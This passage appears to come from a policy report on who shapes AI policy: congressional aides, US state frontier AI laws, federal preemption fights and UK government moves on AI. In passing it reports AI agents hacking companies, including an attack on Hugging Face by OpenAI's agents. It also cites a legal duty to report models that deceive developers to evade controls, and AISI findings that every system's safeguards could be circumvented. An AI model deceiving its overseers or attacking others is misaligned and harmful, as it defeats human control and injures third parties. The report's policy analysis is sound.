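Aides may also affect what a member wants. Kao and Ji estimated the political leaning of bills and found that representatives explained 70 per cent of the differences between offices on the usual left–right scale. Within each party, aides tended to moderate the more extreme members. On a second scale, which captures less partisan disagreements, staff explained about 80 per cent. The method assumes that whoever produces more of an office's bills has more control over their content, but a member could easily let an aide write many bills while dictating what they say.

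If this is right, staff should have more influence over AI policy while the issue cuts across party lines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42 to 2 vote for chip restrictions suggests that parts of AI policy still do. Staff would have less influence if the parties took opposite sides and members began to follow their voters and leaders.

Sharing an aide does not make legislators vote alike everywhere. In *Do State Legislative Staffer Networks Influence Roll-call Voting?*, Landgrave found no consistent evidence of this effect in the lower chambers of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, where one personal aide serves two or more legislators at once. Across the three states combined, legislators from the same party voted the same way about 84 per cent of the time if they did not share an aide and 77 per cent if they did.

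Central personnel departments in these states assign the aides, so legislators have less chance to pick people who resemble them. This reduces the selection problem, but the assignments are not random, and Landgrave avoids a strong causal claim. He argues that state aides are closer to clerks than to political professionals. They often move between legislators, have little time to build expertise, and are expected to keep each legislator's business from the other. The comparison with Congress is inexact because Montgomery and Nyhan mostly studied people who had left one office for another. Still, aides probably have little independent influence where their employers give them little to decide.

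### Expert colleagues

In Congress, a well-informed member can also change how other members vote. Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* examines 289 cases between 1979 and 2015 in which a member joined a committee partway through a Congress, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved to another committee. New committee members quickly learn about the committee's subject, so if colleagues take cues from them, those colleagues should start voting with them more often on that committee's bills.

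Colleagues who had often co-sponsored the new committee member's bills became more likely to vote with that member, with agreement rising by 2.9 percentage points, or about four votes, from an average of 73.5 per cent. The increase was clearest between members of different parties, probably because members of the same party would have voted together anyway.

This design handles selection bias better than most of the staff studies because the timing of a vacancy has little to do with how two members already vote. Party leaders still choose who fills the vacancy, so Fong matched each pair of members with a similar pair in which nobody had joined the committee, and compared how agreement changed in the two pairs.

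Fong then estimated that cues from expert colleagues decide about 18 per cent of all votes in Congress, with a range of 5 to 32 per cent. This figure is less reliable than the 2.9-point estimate because he multiplied the average effect by the number of expert colleagues each member has, which counts a vote twice if two experts on the same committee swayed it.

The study covers legislators, not their staff, but it suggests how an aide's work could spread. An aide who helps one trusted member understand AI testing may indirectly influence colleagues in both parties. None of these studies traces the whole path from an aide's advice to another member's vote.

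### Officials who carry out policy

Officials' work is often easier to measure than legislators' because many officials make the same kind of decision repeatedly. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) studied 16 million public purchases in Russia. It compared the prices that different buyers paid for narrowly defined items, so that an office buying expensive equipment would not look wasteful next to one buying paper. Differences between the officials and organisations in charge explained 39 per cent of the variation in price. Buyers who paid less also did better on other measures of spending quality, so they were not simply accepting poor goods.

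Individuals account for only part of the 39 per cent, because the figure also includes the effect of the organisations they work for. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2018), an earlier version under the same title, put the estimate at 60 per cent. Its explanation is that effective buyers make it cheaper for suppliers to prepare and submit bids.

Best and colleagues found that giving domestic suppliers an advantage in bidding substantially improved procurement in Russia, but only where ineffective officials ran it. A government that copies another country's AI rule may likewise get different results if its officials are more or less effective than that country's.

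Party politics may also affect officials' work. Kao and Ji cite a 2023 study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu as evidence that partisan cycles influence political appointees. They also cite Aneja and Xu, who found that efforts to reduce partisan influence on bureaucrats made them more productive. If that holds in today's federal agencies, it is an argument against Schedule Policy/Career, because career officials who are easier to dismiss are also easier to pressure politically.

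### What carries over to AI risk

The number of bills a member advances and the price a government pays do not measure how much AI risk falls. A bill that weakens testing rules raises an effectiveness score as much as one that strengthens them, and a cheap AI contract may be unsafe. Blocking a harmful bill does not raise a member's House score. The scores also leave out amendments, although Crosson and colleagues report that including them changes little overall. AI policy may be an exception because so much of it goes through the annual defence bill. An aide who gets a chip-tracking rule into that bill could have a large effect but barely change the sponsor's score.

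In these studies, "experience" means years of service in Congress, not knowledge of the subject, so a machine-learning researcher in a first congressional job would count as having none. The House findings are therefore stronger evidence for keeping veteran aides than for recruiting technical experts, and they don't show whether fellowships turn such experts into influential aides. Fong's results do suggest that subject knowledge matters, but he studied elected members whom colleagues already trusted.

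Good staff add most where their employer already has power, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI policy. The results for committee chairs support it, and Kao and Ji reached a similar conclusion by another method. In their model, a strong aide is worth more to a strong representative than to a weak one, while aides on the same team can largely replace one another. From January 2027, new Democratic chairs will control the committees that handle model testing and export controls. An experienced legislative aide to one of these chairs is likely to have more effect than an equally good aide to a member outside those committees.

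The Russian results apply best to officials who make repeated decisions, such as export officers who judge many similar chip licence applications and differ in how closely they check buyers. But even these officers worked within a policy the president had chosen in the H200 case. The results are a poor guide to one-off tasks such as drafting a national AI strategy. Averages over thousands of bills or millions of purchases also cannot show how much depends on a single decision in an emergency, such as whether a tester reports an alarming result or a lawyer finds the legal authority to act on it.

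## US state governments

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which Congress has not done. An industry group counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that year's proposals dealt with matters such as deepfakes and chatbots that do not identify themselves as AI, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* notes, and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

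### Why states have moved faster than Congress

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states when the laws passed. An ordinary bill there needs a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, with no equivalent of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold. In California, party control probably mattered more than the voting rule. The state Senate approved the final text of SB 53, its frontier AI law, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which would have met even a 60 per cent threshold in the 40-seat chamber.

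One-party control speeds up a bill only if the party's leaders want it. Republicans control Utah's government, and in 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former technology sales manager at Google, proposed a frontier safety bill there. A state House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

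Most state legislatures have far fewer staff than Congress, which makes it hard to write a technical law from scratch, but legislators can adapt another state's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. Advocacy groups also help with legislation. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's SB 53. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to draft it.

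Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in 2024 that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Their presence gives legislators easy access to expert witnesses and gives the state clear authority over the firms, but the state also depends on them for jobs and tax revenue. A state can regulate what a company offers its residents even if the company is based elsewhere. Illinois has much less of the industry and has imposed the stricter audit duty.

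### California from SB 1047 to the audit laws

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to run safety tests, and it prompted intense lobbying by the technology industry (Brice, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). It would also have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024) and made companies legally liable for harm their models caused (Michigan Public, 2024). Legislators passed it by a wide margin.

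Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

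He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener built SB 53 around the group's recommendations, relying mainly on transparency instead of liability and shutdown requirements.

Industry opposition narrowed the new bill further. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and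 the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. He had criticised the use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, yet the new law uses a similar test, applying to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. He therefore seems to have been persuaded more by the lighter duties, or the political cover of an expert report, than by a better way of choosing models.

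The final text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a developer above both thresholds to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law sets no standard for the framework, but the state can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large ones must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report dangers. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so embarrassment and lawsuits by others may deter companies more than the fine.

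The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that threatens more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no reported injuries and would probably have qualified only under the deception clause, if at all.

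California returned to AI audits in September 2026, when it enacted two other bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan argued that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

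Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells an audit of compliance with California's AI laws must register, keep records for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest, such as assessing their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that an audit can reduce a company's legal liability, which gives the company some reason to buy one.

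On September 18 Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies and of requiring a government-verified "kill switch". Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. His term ends in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order but not the two statutes.

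### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. New York governors can ask for amendments to a bill after it passes, and MultiState (2025) suggested that Governor Kathy Hochul might use that power to bring the act closer to California's SB 53. She did so when she signed it in December. The legislature's version had banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amended act dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

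Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill as broadly bipartisan, so party control does not fully explain its passage.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and earn over $500 million a year | Much the same companies | Large frontier developers, a category based on the other two laws |
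| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same as California, plus an annual outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
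| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the fines come from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. New York's start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

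The audit is the largest difference between the Illinois act and the California and New York laws, under which officials mostly learn what a company chooses to write about itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from disclosure to verification. But the audit checks whether a developer complied with its own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak one.

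### How a state rule can become a national practice

California's car-emission rules are the usual example of a state changing products elsewhere, because manufacturers found it cheaper to build one version of a car for the whole country than two. AI should fit this pattern well, since a developer usually trains one model for all its customers, and anyone in the country can read a safety framework once it is online. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues on these grounds that the three states have created a "de facto national compliance standard".

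There is less evidence that the laws have changed what developers do. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. California made this practice compulsory. The law may have stopped companies from abandoning it or improved reporting by the less consistent companies, but showing this would require comparing each company's documents from before and after January 2026.

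In a lawsuit challenging a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, Elon Musk's company xAI told the court that it could comply only by "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). If that is true, the law would have affected users in every state. But xAI had a reason to exaggerate, since one of its legal arguments was that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders.

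California's influence on other lawmakers is easier to see. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and within a year New York and Illinois had passed laws much like it. Fiefia's Utah bill used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The House discussion draft of June 2026 used SB 53's revenue threshold and its casualty and damage figures. A federal statute could therefore apply the wording that Wiener and the committee settled on in 2025 to companies everywhere, even if California's law changes little by itself.

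### Preemption and the courts

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court can find a state law preempted because a company cannot obey both laws at once.

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes another attempt that autumn, which also failed.

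On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up the following January. The Commerce Department identifies state laws it considers too burdensome and refers them to the task force. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband programme funds that do not pay for building networks.

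An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the Justice Department's task force with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute, federal lawyers have to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal rules. The Federal Trade Commission may support their case. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

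The Justice Department has supported xAI in two cases, neither of which concerned a frontier safety law.

In Colorado, xAI sued on April 9, 2026 to stop the state's AI discrimination law before it took effect in June. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported that the department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination to promote diversity. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires notices. The litigation may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted to revise the law since signing it in 2024.

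Minnesota has kept its ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the ban violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited to sue until almost three months after the law was signed. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records.

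These cases give almost no guidance on whether SB 53 would survive a challenge. The constitutional objections to Colorado's diversity exception would not apply to it, though a company could argue that the duty to publish safety frameworks compels speech, or that California is regulating AI nationwide. In its first year, the administration's campaign has achieved more by discouraging legislators, as in Utah, than by winning judgments.

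### One national rule or many state rules

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies operating nationwide need one consistent standard. He worries that states will define AI products differently, and cites online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they could use to do it. He thinks small businesses would suffer most and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

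CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate adds little to the argument because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The concern about small businesses is reasonable for laws on hiring tools or chatbots, but it hardly applies to frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall on companies earning over $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "patchwork", but these laws conflict less than that suggests. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 in an emergency, would meet the deadlines in all three states. The extra paperwork is a real burden, though a small one for companies this large.

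A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders and state officials lack access to classified information. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. But he criticised a three-year preemption provision in the proposed Frontier AI Act because it could stop states from responding to new risks. Keith reports that he called three years "a lifetime in AI". In June he and 202 other state legislators had signed a letter against a three-year freeze in a separate House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

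Alan Butler of EPIC proposes that Congress match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve any direct conflicts. This would give companies a common standard while preserving the protections states have already passed. Under SB 53, California's emergency office can similarly accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own. Schruers, Butler and Fiefia doubted on December 1 that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If they are right, preemption without a federal replacement would leave the largest developers with no binding safety duties in the meantime.

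### Influential state posts

A state legislator can write a law that others copy, as Wiener did, and usually has fewer colleagues to persuade than a member of Congress. Committee chairs have the most control. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53 and also wrote AB 1405, one of the two audit laws. Fiefia's bill was defeated in February, but he beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the measure in 2027. Other legislators will pursue similar bills, because Democrats gained full control of six more states in November, Lau and colleagues report.

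California's professional committee staff, called committee consultants, study bills and write the analyses that members read before voting. The legislature last amended SB 53 on September 5, 2025, the committee's analysis is dated September 11, and the Senate took its final vote on September 13. Few legislators could have worked through the bill's technical definitions in those eight days, so many probably relied on the analysis. Consultants therefore have more influence than the personal aides in Landgrave's study of three other states, whose work was more clerical.

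Governors' aides matter because a governor can demand changes to a bill before signing it. In New York, such negotiations produced most of the final RAISE Act. In California, Newsom's choice of a working group determined what kind of bill Wiener could pass. Aides negotiate in private, so outsiders can rarely tell which changes were theirs.

Only attorneys general can sue for fines under the frontier laws, so they decide whether those laws have any force. They also defend state laws against challenges, and an attorney general who disliked a law could neglect to enforce or defend it. Democrats won the office from Republicans in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, which may make those states less willing to yield to the federal task force.

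The agencies that implement state laws also have discretion, though it is less visible. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and the definitions will need further review as training methods change. The Office of Emergency Services designs the incident-reporting system and reviews what developers send. The office was set up to deal with wildfires and earthquakes, so one official who understands AI could improve its work considerably. That official might be the first person in any government to read that a model had deceived its developer. The office can pass the report to the governor or federal agencies, but SB 53 does not let it order the developer to stop.

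## The United Kingdom

A British prime minister whose party has a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass a law even if every other party opposes it. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the party had changed prime minister and reorganised the departments responsible for AI, but it had not introduced a bill containing those rules.

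### How government bills pass

British ministers sit in Parliament and control most of the Commons timetable. MPs called whips organise their party's votes, and an MP who often votes against the party is unlikely to become a minister. At the start of each session, which normally lasts about a year, the monarch reads the King's Speech, in which ministers list the main bills they plan.

MPs debate a bill's principle at its second reading, examine it line by line in committee, and can amend it again before the final vote. The House of Lords, where most members hold their seats for life, then takes it through similar stages. If the Commons rejects the Lords' amendments, the bill goes back and forth until the two houses agree. The Lords can delay most bills by about a year. By convention, they do not vote down bills that carry out the governing party's manifesto promises, and this would have protected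 a frontier AI bill.

MPs who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills, but the Commons reserves only about 13 Fridays a session for them. An opponent can often talk until the time runs out, and supporters need at least 100 MPs to force a vote. Such a bill rarely becomes law unless ministers support it or choose not to oppose it.

### Who decides on AI

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the government's work on AI from 2023 until July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished it on his first day. James Ball (2026) argues in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham scattered responsibility for technology across government. The table is based on the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) and later announcements.

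| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Prime minister's office | Sets priorities, with a new AI Taskforce and an adviser on AI |
| Cabinet Office | Runs AI strategy, the civil service's own use of AI and the AI Security Institute |
| Treasury | Decides how much money each programme gets |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Supports research, chip design and AI companies, and screens foreign investment for security risks |
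| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Handles online safety and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| Security agencies | Assess threats; the National Cyber Security Centre advises on defending networks |

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works across the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends cabinet. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* calls this the most senior position AI has had in a British government. It also quotes Matt Clifford, a former government AI adviser, who called the reorganisation "a big mistake" that would waste time, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up, plus lost productivity. In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to a department, according to *Government admits Burnham's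 Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

A minister who wants a bill must first persuade colleagues whose departments it affects. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. On November 30, Prime Minister Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He can settle such disputes, but only if he gives them time, and he came to office with the cost of living, regional devolution and social care as his priorities.

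The government has moved faster on funding than on legislation. In the autumn the chancellor, John Healey, announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

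### The AI Security Institute

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI models, gave it £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which Hogarth still chairs.

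Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* directed the institute towards chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and away from bias and freedom of speech. The institute gained links with the defence ministry's laboratory and a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

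By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, judging by the comparison with its US counterpart in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That funds a serious research programme but gives AISI no legal right to see a model. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* noted in 2025 that the institute had no statutory powers, although three-quarters of the public wanted it to have them.

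Developers therefore give AISI access voluntarily, but their consent was not enough for a time in 2026, when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. Narayan announced on October 12 that AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In July the Commons science committee had warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", as Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports. A British statute could require companies to submit models before selling them in the UK, but a company facing an American ban would have to choose which government to obey.

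AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. Its main results appear in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*:

- Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025.
- Testers could still get around the safeguards of every system. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement.
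- The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

AISI has probably improved some safeguards, because its staff report weaknesses to developers before a model is released. The size of that effect is hard to know, since developers also test their own systems and want to stop misuse. AISI had little effect on government policy for a long time, and the trends report deliberately made no policy recommendations.

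On November 30, 2026, AISI's leaders published a letter to Burnham. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that existing safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Inc. Russia (2026) explains their reasoning that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes could then carry over into the next models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn of new abilities late. Much of the letter's evidence came from the developers' own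 figures, and AISI acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

Burnham repeated the warning the same day to Parliament's Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI will draft standards on monitoring models, managing risks and being open about automated research. The standards will be voluntary, so AISI's findings have changed the prime minister's diplomacy more than developers' obligations in Britain.

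### The promised frontier AI bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). Ministers planned a short bill that would have made companies submit models to AISI for testing.

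The government postponed its AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025. Kyle then promised a "comprehensive" bill for the next session that would also cover copyright. This larger bill required settling a dispute between AI companies and artists that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Kyle left the post that September, and his successor, Liz Kendall, lost it when Burnham abolished the department. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a Labour politician, blamed the delay on competing priorities.

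After Burnham took office, pressure for legislation grew with reports of AI agents hacking companies:

- On September 7 the government issued an *Artificial intelligence update* that listed no frontier AI bill.
- On September 11 the Cabinet Office rejected a "kill switch", a legal power to shut down a dangerous AI system, while officials explored "targeted interventions", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).
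- On September 14 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.
- On October 12 Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and would look at using the cyber bill to have serious AI incidents and near misses reported.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that Narayan had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident. Her criticism still held after November 30, when Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not mention a frontier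 AI bill.

The government never introduced the promised bill, although few institutions could have blocked it, partly because it did not want to act before Washington did. That reason has weakened since the short bill was first delayed, because American states have passed frontier laws and Trump's administration now examines models before release. Ministers argue more convincingly that blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere. That argument applies more to a kill switch than to a testing or reporting duty, which would give officials useful information wherever a company had trained its model.

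### Backbenchers, committees and the Lords

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher (an MP with no ministerial post), tried to legislate without the government through a private member's bill. It would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around the authorities. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back it, and the government answered that it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

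The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday, November 13. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would get little further without government support. On November 18, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind. This suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

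Amending a government bill is more promising, because ministers have already given it parliamentary time. In March 2026 Sobel and other MPs proposed adding emergency shutdown powers to the cyber bill. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs, including Conservatives, supported the amendment, but the government did not.

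The Lords have more room to press such ideas because no party has a majority there and peers can normally debate every amendment. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes proposals from Lord Tarassenko to give AISI statutory powers and from Lord Birt to create a single cyber regulator. Lord Clement-Jones proposed another version of the kill switch. Ministers resisted, but a month after rejecting the switch they were considering incident reporting in the same bill. Peers may deserve some credit, although the summer's AI attacks would have put pressure on ministers anyway.

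In 2025 the Lords voted to make AI companies disclose their use of copyrighted material. Ministers refused but offered economic and technical assessments and a cross-party group of parliamentarians. When the government is determined, peers can usually win a delay or a promise to study the problem.

Select committees question ministers and publish recommendations. The government normally replies within two months and can reject them. The committees' hearings can still affect when the government makes a decision, and the session on November 30 gave Burnham an occasion to publish AISI's warning and announce his new committee.

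### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has published an unusually detailed account of trying to influence Parliament from outside. According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its staff held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. The main audience was MPs at 42 per cent of the briefings, peers at 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures at 22 per cent. ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support a statement that mentions the risk of human extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

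More than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw it early had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten were the hardest to recruit. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread faster.

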